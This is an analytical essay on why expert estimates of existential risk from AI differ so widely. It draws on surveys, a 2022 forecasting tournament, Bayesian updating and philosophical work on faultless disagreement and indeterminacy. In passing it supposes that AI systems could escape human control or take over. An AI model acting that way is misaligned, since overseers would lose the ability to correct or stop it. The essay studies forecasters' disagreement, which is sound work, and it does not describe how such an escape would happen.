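# Why Experts Still Disagree About AI Risk: Error or an Indeterminate Question?

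## The estimates and the question they raise

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or a collapse or loss of power from which humanity never recovers. Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause one, for instance if people lost control of systems more capable than themselves. Many have estimated the probability of this, which is informally called p(doom). Published estimates run from well below one in a million to more than one in two, and years of argument have done little to narrow the range. People who give high estimates for this century are commonly called the concerned, and those who give low ones the sceptics.

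One side may be wrong about the facts or in its reasoning. Or the question "how probable is it?" may have no single correct answer, so two people could give very different figures without either making a mistake. What to do about the gap depends on which explanation is right, because more research and debate can correct an error but cannot settle a question that has no single correct answer.

### What individuals and surveys report

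Most of the figures in the news come from individuals. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gives about 50%, with no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists all three figures. At the low end, the philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed for a number in 2021, gave 0.00002% by 2070, or one in five million.

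Irving's estimate is 2.5 million times Thorstad's. That ratio means little, because they were answering different questions and people who volunteer estimates in public are not a representative sample. In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question.

In the autumn of 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues, 15% of those invited (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025). For one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A mean that far above the median points to a long tail of high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial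 intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. About one in twenty of these respondents therefore gave 70% or more, and at least as many gave zero or a number that rounds to zero.

The question had no deadline, but that probably explains little of the disagreement. A separate group of 655 respondents got the same question with "within the next 100 years" added. Their median was also 5%, and their standard deviation was 22.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for the group given no deadline. Other changes of format can move answers far more.

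AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. About 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the analysis included 1,580 people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. When the survey team pooled three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only two points. The doubled median doesn't necessarily mean that worry doubled, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest number of changed answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

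The December 2024 answers were still widely spread. The essayist Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median answer was 10%, with a quarter of the researchers putting the risk at 1% or less, another quarter at 25% or more, and answers ranging up to 100%. Hanania concludes that an outsider who would normally defer to an expert consensus has none to defer to here.

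All such figures depend on who answers. The 2024 sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less in the venues AI Impacts uses to decide whom to invite. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience of an event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to nearly the same question before the event. These people were presumably more worried than most, since they had chosen to attend an event about extinction.

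Surveys also tend to leave out experts who think the risk can't be estimated, because a median can only include people who give a number. When the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60–80%, while others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that another group said far too little is known to make an estimate.

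### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, required months of work, whereas a survey respondent may spend a minute on the question. The tournament's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy on short-term questions, and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They estimated the probability of catastrophe and of human extinction from several causes by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and made forecasts on dozens of shorter-term questions.

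Participants worked in four stages. They wrote down forecasts with their reasons, joined teams, read and criticised one another's reasoning, and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid for rationales that persuaded others. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, they also paid for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

The median forecasts of human extinction caused by AI were these:

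| By the year | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | about 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | about 8 |

The ratio between the two groups' medians is smallest for 2100, but the difference between them is largest for that date. Neither comparison is the correct one, and a lot of loose talk about whether the two camps are "converging" comes from switching between them.

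Members of each group also disagreed widely with one another, which the medians don't show. Half of the superforecasters gave estimates below 0.38%, and those estimates differed by many orders of magnitude. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Two of the 29 AI experts gave far lower estimates than the rest, and the other 27 were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between one in a thousand and near certainty. "Experts against superforecasters" is therefore a poor description of the dispute, because most of the disagreement is within the groups.

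The experts were also not a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% figure is the median forecast of the AI specialists who volunteered and gave one, so it shouldn't be quoted as the opinion of AI researchers in general.

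The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports two further results. First, participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. A dispute solely about how AI systems work would not obviously produce that pattern, so some of the disagreement probably comes from more general expectations about how fragile the world is. Second, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite being offered money for persuading others. A smaller project in 2023 brought the concerned and the sceptics together for a closer exchange.

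### Credences and how evidence moves them

All of these figures are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A prior is the credence a person has before taking a given piece of evidence into account.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines how far the evidence should move the prior. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, that is, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

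P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The last fraction, called the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the Bayes factor.

Suppose a concerned researcher starts at 20% and a sceptic at 1%. A laboratory test then gives a worrying result. Both agree that this result had an 80% chance of occurring if AI is going to cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance if it is not, so the Bayes factor is 4. The researcher's odds go from 1:4 to 4:4, or 50%, and the sceptic's go from 1:99 to 4:99, or 3.9%. Both have applied the rule correctly, yet the researcher's odds are still about 25 times the sceptic's, and the gap between their probabilities has grown from 19 to 46 percentage points.

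The same arithmetic shows how large the real disagreements are. Moving from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% to the AI experts' 3% would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 8, and moving from 0.38% to Irving's 50% would take a factor of about 260. No evidence can move someone who starts at zero, since zero multiplied by anything is zero. Most of the zeros in the surveys are presumably shorthand for "very small", but that could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion, which differ by a Bayes factor of about a million.

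Bayes' rule supplies neither the prior nor the Bayes factor. A person has to bring both, and people can dispute both.

### Whether it will happen, and how probable it is now

Whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 is a question about an event, and it will normally have a yes or no answer. The answer could be unclear in some cases, such as if humans lost influence slowly and people in 2100 still disagreed about whether the loss was permanent. In most futures the answer will be clear enough. Nobody knows it today, but it exists or will exist.

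A different question is which probability today's evidence supports, and it is less clear that this question has an answer. In some cases it obviously does. If someone draws one ticket at random from a drum of a thousand, each ticket's chance is one in a thousand, and anyone who knows the set-up and says 30% has made a mistake. An insurer with records of millions of drivers can defend an estimate of the next driver's chance of an accident. In these cases, the contents of the drum or the record of past accidents determines the number, whatever anyone's opinion. For an AI catastrophe, there is no known set-up like the drum and there are no past cases. If one number is nevertheless correct, it must be because today's evidence, properly weighed, supports that number and no other. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence always supports exactly one number.

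Waiting to see what happens does not settle the matter either. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, the person who said 3% and the person who said 0.38% will both have expected that. Long records of many forecasts can provide more evidence than a single outcome.

The two questions are easy to confuse. Discussing the accuracy of their survey, Grace and colleagues remark that when respondents give very different answers, only a limited number of them can be close to the truth. That is sound for a question about when a machine will first do some task, because there will be a date and most of the guesses will be far from it. Applying the same reasoning to the probability of catastrophe requires assuming that today's evidence supports a particular number, which most respondents have missed. Without that assumption, the spread of answers alone does not show that anyone is wrong. It also does not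 show that the evidence supports no particular number, since a class of students can give forty different answers to a hard sum that has only one correct answer.

The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". He may have meant that there is a correct figure but no known method for finding it. His words fit equally well with the view that several figures are reasonable and none is correct. On the second reading, the question is indeterminate, meaning that no single answer is correct, even given all the relevant facts and perfect reasoning.

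The disagreement over the numbers has six candidate explanations:

- People may be answering different questions, about extinction or about disempowerment, within three years or at any time, with or without new regulation.
- The numbers may be unstable, so that the same person would give another figure next month or on another form.
- People may have different evidence, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests with its finding that many skilled machine-learning researchers know little of the core concepts of AI safety.
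- Someone may have reasoned badly from evidence that everybody has, for example by counting the same consideration twice.
- People may start from different priors and then update on the evidence without any slip, like the researcher and the sceptic with their laboratory test.
- Today's evidence may support no single probability, because it leaves a range of numbers open.

Several of these can contribute to one dispute. Williams's 70% covers three years and is conditional on no government or agreement intervening, while the superforecasters' 0.38% covers the rest of the century without that condition. He also gave his estimate four years after they gave theirs, when AI systems could do far more. The gap would be smaller if both had answered the same question, and perhaps smaller still if both had seen the same evidence. The case for indeterminacy has to rest on any disagreement that would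 then remain between people whose answers are steady and whose reasoning contains no mistakes.

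## When a disagreement involves a mistake

People use "mistake" to mean either a false belief or an irrational one, where the believer handled the evidence badly. A belief can be one without being the other, but arguments about AI risk often switch between the two senses.

Suppose a meteorologist studies the pressure charts, runs several weather models that all agree, and predicts a dry Saturday. A front then moves faster than any of the models had forecast, and it rains. Her neighbour had predicted rain because it rained the Saturday before. He was right despite his careless reasoning, but she is still the better person to ask about next weekend, because she reasoned well even though her belief was false.

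It is harder to say what would make a probability false. If the meteorologist had given a 10% chance of rain, the rain would not have shown that her figure was false, since she had allowed for it. We could still ask whether 10% was reasonable given her charts. It is a separate question whether the figure could also be true or false, and what would make it so.

### The argument that someone must be wrong

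Philosophers call a dispute faultless if the two sides hold incompatible views and neither is mistaken. Kölbel (2003), in *Faultless Disagreement*, defines it as a situation with two thinkers, A and B, and a claim p, such that:

- (a) A believes p and B believes not-p;
- (b) neither A nor B has made a mistake.

This differs from a merely verbal dispute, in which people only use a word in different senses and may not disagree. Cohnitz and Marques draw the same contrast in *Disagreements*.

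Most of Kölbel's examples concern taste. Olivia thinks Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the paintings well, and it is hard to see what either has got wrong. One of his footnotes gives a forecasting example, in which Rob believes that Brazil will probably win the World Cup and Mark believes that this is not so. Each has reasoned properly from the probabilities he started with and the information he has received since. People who regard probabilities as personal degrees of belief accept that Rob and Mark can both reason properly and still disagree, even after telling each other everything they know.

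There is a short argument that no disagreement can be faultless. Let p be the claim that the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe this century is at least 1%. A concerned researcher who puts it at 20% believes p, and a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% believes not-p. Kölbel's argument, which he states for any claim whatever, then runs:

1. The researcher believes p.
2. The sceptic believes not-p.
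3. Suppose that p.
4. Then not-p is not true.
5. So the sceptic has made a mistake.
6. Suppose instead that not-p.
7. Then p is not true.
8. So the researcher has made a mistake.
9. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

Lines 4 and 7 rely on the principle that it is true that p if and only if p. Lines 5 and 8 rely on the principle that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true. Line 9 relies on the assumption that either p or not-p holds. The argument applies to any subject, so it works equally well for a disagreement about painters and one about the number of chairs in a room. It doesn't show which of the two people is wrong.

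"Mistake" here means only a false belief, so someone can accept all nine lines and still say that both parties reasoned impeccably. According to Kölbel, the philosopher Crispin Wright in effect took this view in 1992. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu 2020) defends a newer version, on which one party believes something false although both follow the norms of good reasoning. Kölbel finds such a position puzzling. If both thinkers had all the relevant evidence and reasoned from it flawlessly, it is unclear how one of them reached a false belief. If the evidence left the matter open, a flawless thinker should presumably have withheld judgment.

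This objection is weak when the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because much of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet. Two careful people can weigh all the available evidence and one of them can still turn out wrong, like the meteorologist. The objection is much stronger when the question is whether today's evidence supports a probability of at least 1%, because everything that could decide the answer is already available. If someone reasoned perfectly from all the evidence and was still wrong about what it supports, they would have missed a fact that perfect reasoning can't find, and it is unclear what sort of fact that would be. Real people don't reason perfectly, and a mistake in their reasoning may be hard to locate, but anyone who attributes the dispute to error should expect that there is one.

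### Ways of resisting the argument

Contextualists deny that the researcher and the sceptic contradict each other. On the contextualist view, "apples are delicious" is implicitly about the speaker's taste, and "a catastrophe is likely" means that it is likely given what the speaker knows. Each is then talking about their own information, so both can be right.

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that contextualism makes the disagreement disappear. If one person says "My name is John" and another says "My name is not John", they are not disagreeing, and contextualists have to treat disputes about what is likely in the same way, though ordinary speakers don't. In one of MacFarlane's examples, someone says that the thieves are likely to be in Mexico by now, and a friend who has just heard that they were heading north towards Oregon replies that this isn't likely at all.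 The first speaker would naturally take the claim back, and it would be odd to insist that it had correctly described what the speaker knew.

Forecasters talk the same way about their own past forecasts. Someone who gave 0.1% in 2022 and gives 5% today may say that her old figure was wrong, without meaning that she misreported her opinion at the time. Kölbel makes the same point about taste. Someone who no longer thinks Matisse is the better painter can consistently reject her old judgement while correctly remembering that she once preferred him.

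Contextualists can fix some of this by tying "likely" to the information that everyone in a conversation shares. Two people in one conversation would then be arguing about the same thing, but people also disagree with others they have never met. MacFarlane imagines two research groups that don't know of each other. One concludes that an epidemic probably reached humans from birds. The other, working from different data, concludes that this is unlikely and that the epidemic probably came from spores in the soil. Anyone who reads both reports will say that the groups disagree, and so will the groups once they meet. Most estimates of AI risk are like this. A superforecaster in the 2022 tournament and a researcher who answered the 2023 survey have probably never spoken, yet readers compare their numbers and ask which is right.

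Relativists accept that the two sides really disagree, but they change the account of truth. MacFarlane's central idea in *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (2005) is that the truth of a claim can depend on who assesses it, as well as on the situation in which it was made. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, A calls pretzels tasty and B denies it. Both are talking about the same claim, which is true by A's standard of taste and false by B's. Relativists treat claims about what is "likely" the same way, except that their truth depends on the assessor's information instead of taste.

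The principle about belief has to change too. Kölbel, who favours a form of relativism, proposes that it is a mistake to believe something that is not true from one's own perspective. Lines 5 and 8 of the argument then fail, because the researcher and the sceptic may each believe something that is true from their own perspective.

Relativists still have to show that this leaves a real disagreement. One person can accept a claim that another rejects without the two disagreeing. If someone says at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and someone else denies at 3 p.m. that Joe is sitting, both may be right, since they are talking about different times. MacFarlane therefore adds the requirement that the acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate, a working test that he admits is flawed. Relativists can meet this test because at most one of the two is accurate, whoever assesses them. The commentary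 *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism* points out that both parties can agree on this.

Critics object that the idea of "true for" someone is obscure. Harvey Siegel, quoted in the encyclopedia entry, thinks "true for me" is most easily understood as "I believe it", which would mean that relativists have only redescribed the fact that people have different opinions. Gareth Evans asked what a speaker should aim at if the same utterance can be correct now and incorrect later. Kölbel also discusses Huw Price's practical argument that people compare their reasons because they assume one side must be wrong, and that a community without this assumption would lose a good way of pooling its members' knowledge. Kölbel replies that the assumption suits some subjects and not others. It seems to suit AI risk, since the parties have far more evidence to exchange than two people with different tastes in sardines.

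Relativism about "likely" also makes fewer disagreements faultless than it seems to. If assessors differ only in their information, the same claims will be true for two people who have shared all their evidence, so if they still disagree, one of them is wrong by both their standards. To make Rob and Mark faultless after they have talked, a relativist has to count the probabilities they started with as part of their perspectives.

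Some philosophers instead question whether p or not-p has to hold. A man of medium height may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Similarly, today's evidence might leave open every probability from 0.1% to 30%. Some of these are at least 1% and others are lower, so neither "the probability is at least 1%" nor its denial would be determinately true. On this view, there is no fact for line 9 to rely on.

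This option has a serious drawback too, because it conflicts with the principle about truth. If "at least 1%" is not true, then by that principle the probability is not at least 1%. If the denial is not true either, then it is not the case that the probability is not at least 1%. These results contradict each other. A defender of indeterminacy must restrict the principle, or distinguish being true from being determinately true and explain the difference. Someone who makes the distinction but otherwise keeps ordinary logic still has to accept that one of the two people is wrong (line 9), though nothing settles which.

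Wright tried to avoid this in papers of 2001 and 2002 by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a claim can't be false doesn't prove it true. He could then deny that both parties are free of mistakes without asserting that one of them has made one. Kölbel objects that Wright then has no reply to someone who insists that one party is wrong, since he can't deny it either. Wright reserves the treatment for what he calls quandaries, questions on which people don't know what to say, don't know how to find out, and have no reason to think that finding out is possible. Kölbel doubts that matters of taste qualify, because nobody is at a loss to say whether sardines are tasty. The probability of an AI catastrophe fits the description better, and Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to estimate it comes close to the definition. But if it is a quandary, people who confidently assert 20%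 or 0.12% are claiming more than they can justify.

### What a probability claim reports

"The probability is 0.12%" and "the probability is 20%" can't both be true of the same probability, but they can both be false, as they would be if the right figure were 3%. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that at least one of the two people is wrong. Whether the argument applies at all depends on what the sentences are about.

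The two figures might describe an objective chance, one that doesn't depend on what anyone knows, such as the chance that a radioactive atom decays within the next hour. On this reading they conflict and at least one is false, though both may be reasonable guesses. Both are false if the present state of the world already fixes the future, because the chance of an AI catastrophe is then 0 or 1. It isn't obvious that it has a well-defined chance between 0 and 1, and people who give a p(doom) presumably don't mean to take a position on that.

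The researcher's and the sceptic's probabilities might instead be about how strongly a body of evidence supports the prediction of a catastrophe. Whether they conflict then depends on which evidence each person means. Suppose that a die has landed under a cup, and that one person has glimpsed enough to know that the number is even while another has seen nothing. The probability of a six is 1/3 on her evidence and 1/6 on his, and both figures are correct. Once she tells him what she saw, his answer should be 1/3 too. In the same way, 0.12% on the evidence of 2022 and 20% on the evidence of 2026 need not conflict. If the researcher and the sceptic mean the same evidence, their figures do conflict, and whoever is wrong has misjudged what the evidence supports. That is much closer to irrationality than a wrong guess about a physical chance would be. Defenders of uniqueness hold that a body of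 evidence always supports exactly one attitude to a claim, and permissivists deny this.

Speakers seldom specify which evidence they mean. MacFarlane observes that people readily call things likely while admitting that others may know more. They would be more hesitant if their claims were about everything that anyone knows. But if each speaker means only their own evidence, the contextualist's problem returns, and the researcher and the sceptic no longer contradict each other.

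Lastly, a speaker might only be reporting a credence. If one person says "I am 20% confident" and another says "I am 0.12% confident", both statements are true as long as each speaker is sincere and knows how confident they are. Yet the two seem to disagree about AI, and an account of probability statements should explain why.

One explanation begins with the difference between reporting a state of mind and expressing it. Someone who says "it's raining" expresses a belief, but she is talking about the weather, not herself. "It will probably rain" may work in the same way, expressing a degree of confidence without describing it. The philosopher Sarah Moss developed a detailed theory along these lines in a 2018 book. Easwaran's (2018) review, *Probabilistic Knowledge*, explains that Moss takes the content of a belief to be a set of probability assignments, while philosophers more often take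 it to be a set of possible worlds. To believe that life is likelier on Mars than on Mercury is to have credences that belong to the set of assignments giving Mars the higher probability. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, stresses that someone who believes that snow is likely just has a high credence in snow, and needs no further belief about chances, frequencies, bodies of evidence or anyone's psychology.

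*On What Probabilistic Knowledge Could Not Be* writes the content of "the probability that P is 0.6" as the set of probability functions μ for which μ(P) = 0.6. With C for the catastrophe, the two claims about AI become:

- the researcher's claim: {μ : μ(C) = 0.2}
- the sceptic's claim: {μ : μ(C) = 0.0012}

No function belongs to both sets, so nobody can hold both beliefs at once. A bystander can accept that the researcher is 20% confident and the sceptic 0.12% confident, but can't adopt both credences. On this account, the disagreement is that incompatibility between their states of mind, and it doesn't require either person to have made a false report. The disagreement also has practical consequences. If a safety measure is worthwhile only when the risk is above 1%, the researcher will want it and the sceptic won't.

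Linguistic evidence suggests that "probably" does not describe the speaker's state of mind. "Suppose it is raining and I think it isn't" makes sense, but "Suppose it is raining and it probably isn't" does not. If "I think it isn't" and "it probably isn't" meant the same thing, both sentences should make equal sense. The philosopher Seth Yalcin has built arguments on such contrasts. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (2025) lists his work among the objections to the view that having a credence means having a belief about probability. Another objection it lists is that young children and animals may lack the concepts such beliefs would require. Defenders of the view have replied to several of the objections.

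Moss's theory explains the disagreement better than it explains what a mistake would be. Easwaran gives the example of a restaurant whose location is a settled fact, which makes it unclear what could make "it is probably on the left" true. According to MacFarlane, Moss refuses to say that a probabilistic belief is true for one person and false for another. The researcher must then regard the sceptic's belief as false because it is inconsistent with her own, and the sceptic must say the same about hers. MacFarlane thinks this creates a problem for someone who has tossed a fair coin and not yet looked. They believe that heads is 50% likely, and expect to become certain one way or the other after looking. Judged by their current belief, that later belief will be false, even though looking at the coin is obviously an improvement. MacFarlane's solution is relative truth, which has the drawbacks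 already described.

Whether or not credences can be true or false, calling an opponent's credence false adds very little to disagreeing with it, while calling it irrational adds more. An expert can ignore evidence or hold credences that break the rules of probability, and a critic can point this out without first settling whether credences can be true or false.

### Why indeterminacy does not make both sides right

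If the question has no determinate answer, that doesn't make the concerned and the sceptics both right, at least when their claims are about what the evidence supports. Contextualists and relativists, by contrast, can say that both sides are right, or something close to it.

Suppose again that the evidence leaves open every probability from 0.1% to 30% and favours none of them. The researcher says that it supports 20%, and the sceptic says that it supports 0.12%. Both are wrong, because the evidence doesn't single out any number. This requires no unusual logic, since two different exact figures can both be false. Two historians would make a similar mistake if one insisted that the Middle Ages ended in exactly 1453 and the other in exactly 1492, when there is no exact year.

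An indeterminate question can still have wrong answers. If the evidence rules out any probability outside 0.1% to 5%, the sceptic's 0.12% is more precise than the evidence allows, but the researcher's 20% is too high. If the range is instead 2% to 30%, the sceptic's figure is too low. It is then also determinately true that the risk is at least 1%, so a policy that depends on that threshold is well founded even though no single exact probability is the correct one.

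Both parties can avoid the mistake by claiming less. The sceptic could say that 0.12% is her own credence and that she doesn't think the evidence compels it. Or she could replace the single number with a set of probability functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes. But if she reports only her own credence, she gives the researcher no reason to think that 20% is too high. To criticise that figure, she has to make a claim about the evidence, and that claim can be wrong.

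## Question wording and the stability of the answers

Two possible explanations for the disagreement don't require any dispute about AI itself. Experts may have answered different questions, or given figures that they wouldn't repeat a week later.

### Banning the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for verbal disputes in his 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes*. The two parties stop using the word they are arguing over and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not merely about the word, but if they can't, it normally was.

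Chalmers uses an example from William James. A man walks all the way round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves round too, keeping the tree between them. People argue over whether the man has gone round the squirrel. Once they stop saying "go round", they agree on everything. The man was north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and he never got behind it.

Suppose a researcher says her p(doom) is 20% and a sceptic says his is 1%. Without using the term "p(doom)", the researcher might say she means a 20% probability that AI systems will have permanently taken all power by 2100, with most people still alive. The sceptic might mean a 1% probability that AI will have killed everyone by then. They can check whether they disagree by each estimating the probability of the other's outcome. If the sceptic also gives 20% to the loss of power, and the researcher also gives 1% to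 everyone's death, they never disagreed. If the sceptic gives 2% to the loss of power, they do disagree, but by a factor of 10 rather than 20.

People who use "doom" differ most obviously in which outcomes they mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts extinction, permanent disempowerment, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential. It calls a disaster catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 (more than 10% of humans dying within five years) was 2.13%, compared with 0.38% for extinction. Their catastrophe figure is close to the 3% that the AI experts gave for extinction. A reader who treated both numbers as estimates of "doom" would conclude that the two groups nearly agreed, so loose wording can hide disagreement as well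 as create it.

The deadlines and causes that people consider also vary. The concerned and the sceptics disagree much less when they consider a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, one forecaster would attribute the deaths to AI and another to biology. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks into deliberate misuse, systems pursuing the wrong goals, and effects on society that nobody intended, but they cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks in which many fitted no single category.

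Some figures also depend on a condition that people omit when repeating them. The Harvard audience described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* estimated the risk from "unimpeded AI development". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median afterwards was 70%. Someone who gives 70% on that condition but expects governments to impede AI development could, without contradiction, give a far lower figure for the overall risk. The wording probably accounts for only part of the 70%, since the audience was self-selected.

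Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the tournament's organisers spent about six months on definitions. In earlier writing on AI risk, he had found definitions ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. He says participants got about three pages on what counted as an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

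One could try banning "probability" as well, but most attempts to restate the dispute bring back a word like "likely" or "expect". Chalmers makes an exception for such cases, because some concepts may be so basic that no simpler words exist for restating a dispute about them. Failing to restate such a dispute doesn't show that it is verbal. The researcher and the sceptic would probably still make different choices about an expensive precaution even if they cared equally about the future, which suggests that they disagree about more than the meaning of "probability".

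### One set of beliefs, many figures

A single person with consistent beliefs can truthfully report very different values of p(doom). Suppose that a researcher gives a 10% probability that AI more capable than people at practically everything arrives by 2035, 40% that it arrives by 2050, and 80% that it arrives by 2100. She thinks that no lesser AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and that if one comes, it will come soon after this AI arrives. Whatever the date of arrival, she gives these probabilities to what follows:

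- People lose control of AI and everyone dies: 4%.
- People lose control permanently but survive: 12%.
- Someone uses AI as a weapon and everyone dies: 1%.
- A regime uses AI to hold power for ever: 8%.
- None of these happens: 75%.

To get the probability of an outcome by some date, she multiplies the probability that advanced AI arrives by then by the probability of the outcome if it does:

| What "doom" means | Calculation | Her p(doom) |
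|---|---|---|
| Any existential catastrophe, if advanced AI arrives | 4% + 12% + 1% + 8% | 25% |
| Any existential catastrophe by 2100 | 80% × 25% | 20% |
| Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, by 2100 | 80% × 16% | 12.8% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 80% × 5% | 4% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 40% × 5% | 2% |
| Extinction through loss of control, by 2035 | 10% × 4% | 0.4% |

Her 25% is an average over two policy scenarios. She thinks there is a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives without strong regulation, with a risk of 35%, and a 40% chance that it arrives with strong regulation, with a risk of 10%. The average is therefore 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 25%. If an interviewer asks about a world without strong regulation, she can say 35%, which is almost 90 times the last figure in the table. Someone who heard only those two figures would probably attribute them to two people, one concerned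 and one sceptical.

Now suppose that a sceptic gives 1% for any existential catastrophe by 2100, compared with her 20%. He may agree that the risk is 25% if advanced AI arrives, but think there is only a 4% chance of its arriving this century. This dispute passes Chalmers's test, because she accepts the sentence "advanced AI will probably arrive by 2100" and he rejects it. They disagree about a fact about the world, namely how fast AI will progress, so arguing about how dangerous it is would not resolve their dispute.

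The same arithmetic can show how much of an actual gap wording might explain. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety, which also has a strong record on short-term questions, gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no catastrophe came before AI of the relevant kind. The tournament's superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction and 2.13% for catastrophe. If they also believed in a 25% chance of takeover, they would have to think that a takeover leads to extinction at most about 1.5% of the time (0.38 divided by 25) and kills a tenth of humanity less than 9% of the time (2.13 divided by 25). Those beliefs aren't absurd, since AI systems in control might have no reason to kill anyone, but they are optimistic enough that the two groups probably also disagree about how likely a takeover is.

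In a 2021 survey, 44 people working on AI risk gave a median probability of 30% that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended. That could include a future in which nobody dies and most people are content. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noticed that the answers were much more pessimistic than earlier public estimates from similar people. The commenter suggested different definitions, different time horizons and an unusual sample as possible reasons, but doubted that any of them could explain so large a difference.

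### What rewording did in the surveys

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys that assign different versions of a question at random. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They also asked nearly everyone about the long-run impact of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

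| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

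The answers about losing control are higher than they should be. If people's inability to control AI causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the first can't be more probable than the second. Yet the median estimate for the narrower event was twice as high. The difference of 3.2 points between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and a smaller sample in 2022 gave the same two medians. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. The question is also ambiguous, and some respondents may have assumed the loss of control and estimated only the chance that it would lead to extinction. Since nobody answered both versions, the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent.

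The fourth question had a mean answer of 9%, when it should have been at least as high as the mean over the other three, which was about 16.6% when weighted by the number of respondents. Anyone who thinks that extinction would require high-level machine intelligence should give at least as high a probability when told to assume that it exists, and "extremely bad" seems, if anything, broader than extinction. The respondents were mostly the same people, answering in the same survey. Having to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes probably reminded them of how many other outcomes were possible.

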